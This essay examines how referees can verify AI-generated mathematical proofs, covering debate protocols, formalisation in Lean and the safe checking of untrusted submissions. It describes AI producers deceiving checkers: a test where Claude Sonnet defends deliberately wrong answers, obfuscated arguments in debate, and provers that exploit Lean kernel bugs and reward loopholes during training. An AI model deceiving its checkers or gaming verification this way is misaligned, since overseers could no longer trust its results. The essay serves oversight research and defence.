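Chen and colleagues give the underlying reason, crediting a recent proof by other researchers. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 unrelated judgements are all right. An error in one can't be detected from the others, so the checker has to test them all. An informal proof is much like this, since one false step can invalidate it.

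They therefore look for cases that tolerate more error. In one such case, the conclusion stays the same even if a small share ε of the judgements changes, and the checker needs about 1/ε random tests times a factor that depends on how sure she wants to be. For example, if a conclusion can be wrong only when more than 10% of the judgements behind it are wrong, 30 random tests will miss the problem at most about 4% of the time (0.9^30). A conclusion drawn from hundreds of medical studies might have this property, but a proof with 1,000 necessary steps doesn't, because ε would have to be less than 1/1,000.

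Chen and colleagues suggest creating slack by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This makes each judgement more reliable, but it doesn't make a proof more tolerant of a false step. They also show that one query is enough if the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. That condition is again algebraic, and we have no reason to expect experts' opinions of lemmas to meet it.

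### Debate

The other way to save the checker's time is to have a second AI model look for flaws. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). The producer defends a claim, the second model disputes it, and developers train both to win. The producer divides its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent chooses one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge. If an argument has 1,024 steps and each round halves the part in dispute, the checker has to judge only one step after ten rounds.

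Irving and colleagues proved that debates between ideal players can settle every question in PSPACE, even when the judgements come from a black box. A second model can thus make up for what a single producer can't provide. But the method requires that the two models be about equally capable, that one of them be truthful, and that lying be harder than refuting a lie. Training the opponent to win rewards it for finding flaws, but doesn't ensure that it can find them.

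In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a faulty step that neither the checker nor an honest opponent can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from Barnes. Suppose N is a 600-digit number, the product of two different primes of about 300 digits each. Both models can use the Miller–Rabin test to show that N is composite, but neither can find its factors, because factoring such numbers is so difficult that widely used encryption relies on that difficulty.

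The dishonest producer claims that N is prime. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the producer splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges. It states one lemma for each range, such as "no number in range 17 divides N". Together the lemmas imply that N is prime, but one of them is false.

The opponent knows that one lemma is false, but it can do little better than guess which one. If it picks the right range, the producer splits that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and the opponent has to guess again. There are about 10^300 numbers to cover, so after about 100 rounds the checker divides N by a single number. That number almost certainly isn't a factor, so the dishonest producer wins.

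Mathematicians have been in the opponent's position, as Simpson was with his counterexample and the American and Japanese topologists were with their contradictory proofs.

A sensible checker would let the opponent present the Miller–Rabin test instead of naming a lemma. But many false claims can't be refuted independently like this, and then the opponent can say only that the proof must have a flaw somewhere. If that were enough to win, an opponent could also defeat every long correct proof. The 2026 paper reports that obfuscation also arose naturally in earlier experiments, so a good debate procedure has to deal with it.

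### Writing out every step

The procedure Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023 avoids the problem by requiring the producer to write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a human to judge. The opponent reads the whole argument and names one step it considers false, and the checker judges only that step. If the argument is correct, the checker will find nothing wrong with the named step and the producer wins. An honest opponent can find a false step, if there is one, by checking every step.

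Doubly-efficient debate is so named because it limits the work of both the honest model and the checker. For an argument of T steps, the honest side needs only slightly more than T steps of computing, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T becomes. The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. In the prime-number example, the dishonest producer could no longer stop at 1,000 lemmas. It would have to write out about 10^300 divisions, which is impossible.

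Mathematicians could use something like this procedure with the detailed proofs that AI producers can write. The referee would have much less to do than read the whole proof, provided the opponent is competent. But the result described so far assumes that a human gives the same, correct verdict whenever asked about a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for judgements that vary. In that version, a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time and an incorrect one at most 40%, and repeating the debate can widen the gap.

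The number of judgements in this second version depends on a quantity K. If the chance of a favourable judgement shifts by at most x on every question, the chance of accepting the conclusion may shift by at most Kx. The method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Proofs do badly here. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and needs every one of them. If the chance that a judge rejects a step rises from zero to 0.1%, the chance that the whole proof passes falls from 100% to

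0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

The conclusion shifts by over 600 times as much as each judgement, far above the square root of 1,000 (about 32). So when experts are unsure about individual steps, the theorem gives no reduction in checking for such a proof.

Even the fixed number of human judgements can be impractically large. When K = 1, the constants in the published procedure require about 20 million judgements of a disputed step. Those constants seem to have been chosen to make the proof convenient, and the researchers' own formal version in Lean uses different ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if the human judges are consistently wrong about some kinds of step.

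### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The 2026 paper, a corrected version of a preprint from 2025, deals with obfuscation without requiring the full argument. Its prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. The opponent, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the false lemma, only to say how likely each lemma is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The producer states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
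2. The producer divides the claim into a few subclaims and says whether the estimator's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. The producer gains if these imply that the earlier probability was off in the direction it named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The producer chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that.
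5. In the last round a human judges a small claim, and the producer gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can estimate that the main claim is false, that exactly one of the 1,000 lemmas is false, and that each has a 1/1,000 chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent. To get a large reward, the producer has to find a lemma whose probability is badly wrong. If it picks a true lemma and correctly claims that 99.9% was too low, it gets almost no reward. Picking the false lemma would get it a large one, but it doesn't know which lemma that is either. The estimator can thus defeat an obfuscated argument without locating the flaw.

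Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a completeness result for this debate: an honest producer that can answer every subclaim earns at least a certain average reward, as long as its argument is stable. They also prove a soundness result: against any given producer, some estimator can reduce the average reward roughly in proportion to how often the producer's answers are wrong. This estimator needs more computing power than the producer, by a limited factor. The factor includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, so it grows very quickly with q. For ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, so the producer would have to present the 1,000 lemmas a few at a time.

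An argument is stable with parameter ρ if changing the truth of each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. In one of the paper's examples, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Here ρ = 4, regardless of the number of studies.

By contrast, a theorem may need all ten of its lemmas. If each lemma has a 1% chance of being false, and no two are ever false together, the proof fails 10% of the time. So ρ = 10, the number of lemmas. Developers who train models this way need on the order of ρ^d debates before the rewards begin to distinguish honest producers from dishonest ones, where d is the number of times the argument divides. A proof that divides into ten parts three times has 1,000 steps and would need on the order of 1,000 debates, so the method saves little compared with disputing steps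 at random.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so the main effect of this weakness is that the checker can't confidently accept some correct proofs. The researchers give mathematical proofs as a likely example of arguments that depend precisely on every part. They suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims of a debate and using prover-estimator debate for the less exact ones.

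The theorem also leaves much about practice unproved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a suitable estimator exists by constructing one using the true answers, which nobody would have. Experiments would have to show whether training can find such an estimator. The guarantee covers averages over many questions, so a referee can't use it to determine whether a particular proof is right. The debate experiments that the paper cites give some encouraging results, but they use standard question sets and mostly have language models as judges. The problems the researchers list for future work include systematic errors by human judges and models that hide information in their subclaims.

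The main theorem in the paper's first preprint was faulty because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they co-authored the new version.

### A test with a deceptive producer

In most practical cases a checker questions a single model, and no theorem limits how often it can deceive her. The September 2026 deception test from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, described earlier, was such a case. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could challenge the producer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted Sonnet's deliberately wrong answers to 6.1% of the 198 science questions, and to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence.

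The same pair of models had also answered these questions without any instruction to deceive. Sonnet's first answer was wrong on 47 of them, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers (15%) unchanged. In the deception test, Sonnet defended wrong answers to all the questions, including easy ones on which Haiku could probably see the mistake. Its honest errors were presumably on harder questions, where Haiku was also more likely to miss the mistake. The results therefore don't show that honest errors are more persuasive than lies.

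Results from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, support the same conclusion. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was correct. The researchers suggest that a questioner without the necessary knowledge may challenge only the parts it partly understands. A referee who questions a model about an unfamiliar field could easily do the same.

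The 6.1% and 9.1% figures cover only two strategies, as the researchers warn, and even repeating one of them would raise the chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 9.1% chance, at least one of ten attempts would get a wrong answer accepted 61% of the time. With 20 rounds of Freivalds' test, the chance that a wrong matrix product is accepted in any of ten attempts is at most about one in 100,000, whatever the strategy.

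### What a seminar can establish

Mathematicians already question producers at length by inviting them to give seminars. Someone asks why a certain sum is finite, and the speaker explains or admits that she hasn't checked. The audience can learn why the theorem is true, which steps worry the author and whether the method might solve other problems. The author may learn something too, as Voevodsky did when he found his false lemma during his own lectures. Freivalds' test can make a checker almost certain that C is the right product, but it doesn't give her or the producer this kind of understanding.

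A seminar's verdict is less secure. The audience asks about whatever catches its attention, which the speaker can influence by dwelling on some parts and hurrying through others. This mostly helps when the speaker is honest, but a speaker who wanted to hide a flaw could use it to steer questions away from the flaw. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier experiments in which people questioned a single person assigned to argue for an answer. The questioners reached many of their wrong verdicts because that person obscured the relevant evidence.

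A referee who questions an AI model can get much of the benefit of a seminar if she separates the answers that help her understand from those she counts as evidence. If the model explains why a sum is finite and she can then prove it herself, that step no longer depends on the model's honesty, but she can't rely on a mere assurance that the step is standard.

The same paper proposes a way to keep the producer from controlling the questions. Before the exchange, the checker lists everything that must hold for the claim to be true. In each round, with a probability fixed beforehand, she tests a randomly chosen item from the list. Otherwise she follows up on the conversation. The guarantee depends only on the random tests, so the producer can't weaken it by steering the other questions.

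For a long list, however, this guarantee takes many checks. The researchers consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. Even if she tests a random requirement in every round, she needs more than 300 passed checks to limit the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%. If she made no mistakes, she could find out whether the schedule is faulty by going through the list once. Likewise, a referee with a list of 100 lemmas would do better to read them all, if she can.

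The referee should also have the producer commit to a final text of the proof before she asks anything, because a revised proof needs checking again. Unlike a human, an AI producer can be copied, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the checker question separate copies of a model that can't see one another's answers. A referee can do this by asking about the same lemma in a fresh session. If the copies give conflicting answers about whether the lemma needs a certain assumption, at least one answer is wrong, and she knows where to look. She learns much less if the answers agree, since both may contain the same mistake.

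## Making sure the formal proof and the written claim say the same thing

If a producer supplies a formal proof, a program called the kernel can check every step, so the referee doesn't have to question anyone about the steps. She still has to find out what the kernel has checked. Two translations connect the written paper with the formal proof. One turns the informal theorem into a formal statement, and the other turns the written argument into a formal argument for that statement. The kernel checks only whether the formal argument proves the formal statement, not whether either translation is accurate.

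If the theorem is mistranslated into a formal statement with a different meaning (a misformalisation), the program may have certified a different theorem. If only the argument is mistranslated, the program has still certified the intended theorem, but nobody has checked the proof in the paper.

### How a statement goes wrong

In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another has to give a natural number again, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose someone claims that the equation x − 5 = 0 has two different solutions. This is false, but one might write it in Lean as

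∃ x y : ℕ, x ≠ y ∧ x - 5 = 0 ∧ y - 5 = 0

which means "there are natural numbers x and y that differ, and both solve the equation". Lean accepts the proof x = 0, y = 1, because 0 − 5 and 1 − 5 both come out as 0. With the symbol for the integers, ℤ, in place of ℕ, the statement is false and has no proof. Division has a similar trap, since Lean counts 2/0 as 0.

Another kind of misstatement contains a hypothesis that nothing satisfies. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so such a theorem is easy to prove, but proving it establishes nothing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about a repeating sequence whose shortest period is N. An early formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. If zero counts as a smaller number, no sequence qualifies, because every sequence matches itself after a shift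 of zero places.

Sometimes the informal problem is already wrong. One problem in the same study is to show that, for every whole-number solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, x + u√3 is a power of 2 + √3, where u = y − 2x. This is false for x = 1, y = 4, since u is then 2 and 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. Someone had swapped x and u, because u + x√3 does give 2 + √3. The formal version repeats this mistake and adds another, as it omits the condition u = y − 2x.

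### How common these errors are

People acting in good faith often write formal statements that don't match the written claim. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems in Lean, contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and that its maintainers had merged 511 corrections of misformalisations. That is about one correction for every seven statements. The share of statements with errors may be lower, because one statement may need several corrections, or higher, because other errors may remain unnoticed.

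The team behind the Annals dataset spent ten months writing its 50 formal statements by hand, and reviewed each one in depth for missing hypotheses and wrong edge cases. Three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol, still found mistakes in the formalisation of 11 papers (22%), which the team corrected before release. Nobody had reported another mistake by October. The 50 papers were also among the easier ones to formalise, because for 36 of them Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained every definition the statement needed.

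Copying the published theorems more literally would not have solved the problem, since seven of them omit an assumption they need. One of the seven is an inequality that fails when a certain logarithm is 0. Experts also leave conventions unstated, such as which meaning of "solution" they intend. When the team couldn't tell, they asked the authors. Asking is reasonable when the author is honest, but a producer that wants its proof accepted could answer with whichever meaning fits the proof.

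Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for defects on a larger scale, in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Their programs checked 10,318 problems across 13 versions of these collections and raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the program also proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding numbers that refute the statement. The totals count some problems more than once, because seven of the 13 versions belong to a single collection. About half of the 398 also seem to be unproved assumptions in a file, which are dangerous but aren't mistranslations. Many of the other warnings are harmless. The study therefore shows that defects are widespread in these collections, but it doesn't give the share of faulty statements.

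Some defects make a problem impossible to solve. The researchers gave two AI provers 20 problems with proven defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. An error of this kind hurts an honest producer but doesn't get a false claim accepted. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because a proof can then be accepted without establishing the written claim.

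Suppose a collection has 1,000 hard conjectures, and that 50 of the formal statements are accidentally much too easy. If an AI prover can prove 2% of the 950 correct statements and 80% of the easy ones, it will prove 19 real conjectures and 40 misstated ones. Only 5% of the statements are faulty, but they account for

40 / 59 ≈ 68%

of the accepted proofs. Something like this happened with Erdős Problem 124. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version that was weaker than what Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the misformalisation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

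### Who should write the statement

A producer that is allowed to choose the formal statement as well as write the proof can retry both. If each version of the statement has an independent 5% chance of being much too easy to prove, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will be. A program that keeps rewriting the statement until Lean accepts the result will tend to end up with such a version.

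In spring 2026, Meta claimed a library of 45,000 verified Lean declarations from its attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks. It had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by using other AI models. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes the reactions of Lean users. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. These comments come from an online discussion rather than a systematic audit, but the people who made them had looked at the code.

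To prevent a mismatch, someone the reader trusts can write the formal statement to be proved in a separate file before the producer submits a proof. A checking tool can then reject a submission that proves anything else. The Annals team published its 50 statements without proofs, and outsiders submit proofs to LeanEval, a public site that checks them. By 2 October the site had accepted proofs of 40 of them.

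The file also has to set the definitions. If the target says that a function is smooth and the producer may define "smooth", the producer could choose a definition that every function satisfies. The Annals team therefore took definitions from Mathlib where it could, and reviewed the few it had to write itself. The need to supply definitions limits which theorems can be handled this way. The team considered 207 papers and judged that for 30 of them, the definitions alone would be a major research project.

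A trusted person can still write a faulty statement, as the 11 mistakes show, and a producer can exploit the fault without having introduced it, so it makes sense to test a statement before anyone tries to prove it. One test is to exhibit an object that satisfies all the hypotheses, which shows that they don't contradict each other. Another is to check that the statement gives the right results in known special cases. The Annals team also told its AI auditors to look for simple proofs and disproofs, since an easy proof of a deep theorem suggests that the statement is wrong. Older models were not reliable enough for their judgments to be final. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known defects, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct.

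A new theorem may have no statement until the producer announces its result. In that case, a colleague could formalise the informal claim without seeing the producer's formal version, then ask for a formal proof that the two versions are equivalent. If nobody can prove this, she can compare the two versions to look for a difference in meaning.

Checking that the formal statement matches the written claim doesn't take longer when the proof is long. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem's statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

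### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had proved that such a flow can. The company published a written proof and a formal proof in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to formalise the proof and verify the formalisation.

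OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the written proof, constructs a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unbounded velocity in finite time, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the construction needs an outside force. The opening summary in OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the force, but the description of OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, does, and says that OpenAI has proved alternatives C and D of the official problem, in which one may choose both a smooth starting state and a smooth force. The theorems don't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

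The repository also contains target files for an outside checking tool. This is good practice, but OpenAI published the files itself, so they are not an independent statement of the problem. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result can compare the Lean statement and its definitions with the Clay Institute's official description, which is independent and much older than the proof. This comparison is far less work than reading the proof.

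Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. In a preprint of 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code does not verify the argument in OpenAI's paper, though they do not dispute that the formal theorem is correct.

People use the word "autoformalisation" for two tasks. In the easier one, someone has already translated the theorem correctly, and an AI system uses the written proof as a guide to finding a formal one, revising its attempt until Lean accepts it. In the harder one, the system has to translate the whole text, including every definition, lemma and argument, without changing the meaning. Lean's acceptance is enough for success only in the easier task.

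A toy example shows the difference. The theorem says that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a wrong proof based on the factorisation

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².

At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so the factorisation is false. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1), whose factors are both nonnegative for the values of x in question. They asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but someone who took this as a check of the original argument would believe a false factorisation.

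In a second example, the written proof was correct, and ChatGPT returned a different correct proof in Lean. Both show that a certain sum computed from a symmetric matrix is nonnegative. The written proof first changes coordinates so that most entries become zero, while the Lean proof adds up the squares of the original entries.

### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper starts with a smooth function F that repeats in two directions and averages to zero. It looks for a function φ whose rate of change along a fixed slanted direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of φ and its derivatives in terms of those of F. If |G|ᵣ stands for the largest value, ignoring sign, that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes, the two versions are

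paper: |φ|ₘ ≤ C · |F|ₘ₊₄

Lean: |φ|ₘ ≤ K · |F|ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker, because it requires control of one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs break F into waves and get φ by dividing the wave with frequency k by a number that may be as small as a constant times 1/|k|, which uses up one derivative. With four more derivatives of F than of φ, the waves still shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough in two dimensions for their sum to be finite. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary lemma that makes them shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so it needs a fifth derivative. The counting works in both versions, so nothing here suggests that the paper's estimate is false, but Lean hasn't checked it. Bastounis and colleagues found the same requirement of five derivatives elsewhere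 in the code.

The other mismatch is in a bound on pressure, which the paper uses to prove that two solutions of the equations are identical. Let w be the difference between their velocities. Within a region of size R, let B measure how large w is and A how quickly it varies from place to place. The two bounds are

paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]

Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

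The last terms of the two bounds agree when multiplied out, but the first terms differ, and only the Lean bound involves A. If w were zero everywhere, the paper's bound would be 0 and the Lean bound would be C/R². The paper's argument also cites a published theorem about an operator, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operator. A referee verifying the paper's bound therefore still has to check that citation.

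Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which lemma or bound worried them, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. AI models may be useful for comparing the two versions of a particular lemma, but these prompts don't show how well a model would do without being told where to look.

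### What the mismatch means for the proof

The study doesn't show that OpenAI's theorem is false or that its written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the researchers, said they were calling the written proof neither wrong nor correct (Reed, 2026, *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*). He thinks the Lean code does contain a solution of the problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If he is right, someone who needs only the theorem can use it and ignore the paper, but a referee needs to read the paper for anyone who wants to cite Lemma 8.6 or learn the method.

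This matters because most mathematicians will want to learn from the written version, which is hard to referee. It is 166 pages long, and James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

Bastounis and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they write that this process may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. A formal proof of the theorem at least shows that the paper's conclusion is true. If a lemma verified in Lean implies the corresponding lemma in the paper, then the paper's lemma is also true. We can't infer from two detailed mismatches how many of the other lemmas correspond. But the producer should have to show the correspondence, and can do so with a table matching each written lemma to a formal one.

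The table alone isn't enough if the producer might be dishonest or careless. A trusted mathematician could also write the paper's main lemmas into the target file alongside the theorem. If the file had contained the estimate with m + 4, the existing Lean proof with m + 5 would not have passed as a proof of it. This would take a lot of work for a long paper, since each additional statement is another chance to make a mistake. It would also verify only the lemmas, not the reasoning between them. But it would stop a producer from using a verified theorem to lend credibility to a false lemma, which other people might then cite. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's paper contains such a lemma.

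OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. After a meeting of mathematicians on 29 October, Hindustan Times reported the company's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The article mentions no revision of the paper or the code. The reply is plausible and consistent with the study, but if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one that isn't in the paper.

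It is less clear how much OpenAI originally claimed. Reed writes that the company presents the two proofs as identical. The repository is described only as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That phrase could mean the main theorems alone, although many readers would expect it to include the lemmas. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by stating which of the written lemmas Lean had verified.

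### Can a program guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument begins with an imaginary textbook that lists infinitely many polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The textbook picks one of them, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

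has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is trivial if n exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest exception, and r is undefined. For example, the polynomial equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. Lean will still accept a translation, because its standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes n = 0 and r = 1, and the identity holds. Subtraction causes the same problem, because there too Lean supplies a value that ordinary mathematics does not.

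A faithful translator, on this account, must refuse when r is undefined, so it has to determine whether n exists. The researchers prove that for k ≥ 9 no program can decide this correctly for every polynomial on the list, even with help from an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops, which no ordinary program can do in all cases. The researchers obtain a sequence of ever harder problems by allowing more complicated definitions of n. Their slogan means that a translator that always gives the right answer, either a faithful translation or a refusal, would have to solve problems at every level of this sequence.

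The theorem is less discouraging than the slogan, because it rules out only a program that never makes a mistake and never says "I don't know" on an infinite family of texts, including extremely difficult ones. A program that may leave some cases undecided can still be right whenever it answers. It could also translate the remark with an explicit assumption that n exists and report that the author hasn't proved this, as a good referee would. The reader would then learn exactly what is missing, though Bastounis and colleagues could object that the translation changes what the author wrote.

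The theorem also doesn't establish how often translations go wrong in ordinary papers, or whether a person can recognise a mistranslation. A person can see that m + 5 is not m + 4 without solving the halting problem. The researchers' more useful point is that Lean's acceptance doesn't show that a translation has kept the meaning. One can try to get around this by having an AI model translate the Lean proof back into English, but they note that someone then has to check that translation too.

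## Running a proof checker on an untrusted submission

Once a referee is satisfied with the formal statement, she can leave the proof to Lean. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever produced it, but the producer's honesty still matters because other software prepares what the kernel reads and displays its result. A submission can also run its own code while this happens. A producer that wants a false theorem accepted can attack any part of this process.

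### What the reader has to trust

The kernel has to apply its rules correctly, and the rules must not lead to a contradiction. If a single bug lets the kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1, someone can extend it to a proof of any statement, true or false.

The reader also has to accept the axioms, which are the statements a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second is a version of the axiom of choice, which lets one pick an element from every nonempty set in a collection. The third lets one treat related objects as the same object, as mathematicians do when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as one fraction. Nearly all mathematicians accept these. But a Lean file can declare further axioms, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, called `sorry`, which it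 also records as an axiom.

The software around the kernel matters because most users look at the display, not the kernel's output. Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a theorem it accepts as proved. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed these marks beside an absurd proof that exploited a flaw outside the kernel.

Finally, the computer has to carry out the kernel's instructions correctly. Running the check on several machines guards against most accidental faults.

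### Why it matters that a submission can run code

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Its users write programs called tactics that search for proof steps, and Lean runs these while it compiles a file. A referee who compiles an untrusted file is therefore running a stranger's program on her computer. That program could alter other files, including the library that defines the terms in the theorem, or interfere with the software that reports the verdict.

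The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives different advice for "honest" and "malicious" submissions. A submission is honest if it is intended as a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes and bugs. It is malicious if its code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, as a worst-case assumption.

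Mario Carneiro designed another system, Metamath Zero, with hostile producers in mind. The reader works with a short specification, written for a person to read, that contains the axioms, the definitions and the theorem. A separate file contains the proof, which the verifier treats as untrusted data. The producer can create the proof file with any software, however buggy or hostile, because none of that software runs on the reader's computer. Carneiro also kept the verifier small because he aimed to prove it correct down to the machine instructions.

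Lean users can get a similar separation by running the submission's code once, in a closed environment, and saving the result as an export. They do all further checking on the export, which is a long list of definitions and proof steps with no code to run.

### The procedure

A referee who doesn't trust the producer can proceed in this order:

1. Compile the submission in isolation. A sandbox cuts the code off from the network and from the rest of the computer. If compilation succeeds, she exports the proof.
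2. Compare the result with the trusted target file, which should import only Mathlib. A tool checks that the submission proves exactly this theorem, using the same definitions.
3. List the axioms. Anything beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation, and `sorry` means that part of the proof is missing.
4. Replay the proof in a fresh kernel, meaning a new copy that has never run alongside the submission's code.
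5. Run an independent checker, which is a kernel that other people wrote, preferably in another programming language.

The order matters because steps 2 to 4 give reliable answers only if the submission's code can no longer influence them. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, so it could not affect anyone who replayed the proof separately.

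Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, carries out the first four steps and can call other kernels for the fifth. The Lean manual recommends it whenever a submission might be malicious. SafeVerify, an earlier tool from the Lean community, takes compiled versions of the trusted file and the submission, compares them, checks the axioms and replays the proof. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has also included `lake check`, a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the command's "paranoid" mode adds four more kernels and a version of the official one that stops if the computer's memory becomes corrupted.

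Checking tools protect only the people who run them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a 12 November post by Kevin Buzzard with four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean project: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the tests for kernel exploits on many of OpenAI's October results.

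Size is another obstacle to independent checking. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and de Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million. He writes that the current way of using outside kernels does not scale to such projects, so the largest submissions are the hardest to check independently as well as the hardest for people to read.

### What training does to a formal checker

A checker used in training processes far more attempts than one used by a referee. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 problems that are too hard for it, with 64 attempts at each, and one attempt in 1,000 happens to get through a loophole in the checking software. The checker will accept about 64 of the 64,000 attempts, none of them a real proof. The model can learn only the loophole from these problems, because no other attempts are rewarded.

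In 2025, Lean users reading proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found that some relied on a bug in Lean. DeepSeek had reported that the smaller version of the model solved competition problems that the larger one did not, and had attributed this to a skill the smaller version learned in training. The developers of LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model from March 2026, also had to repair its reward after training exposed loopholes.

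Such a repair also makes it possible to measure the damage. If 90 out of 100 proofs pass the old check and only 60 of those pass the repaired one, a third of the accepted proofs were worthless. Comparing the pass rates of models trained before and after the repair is less exact, because the later model may also be better or worse at real proofs.

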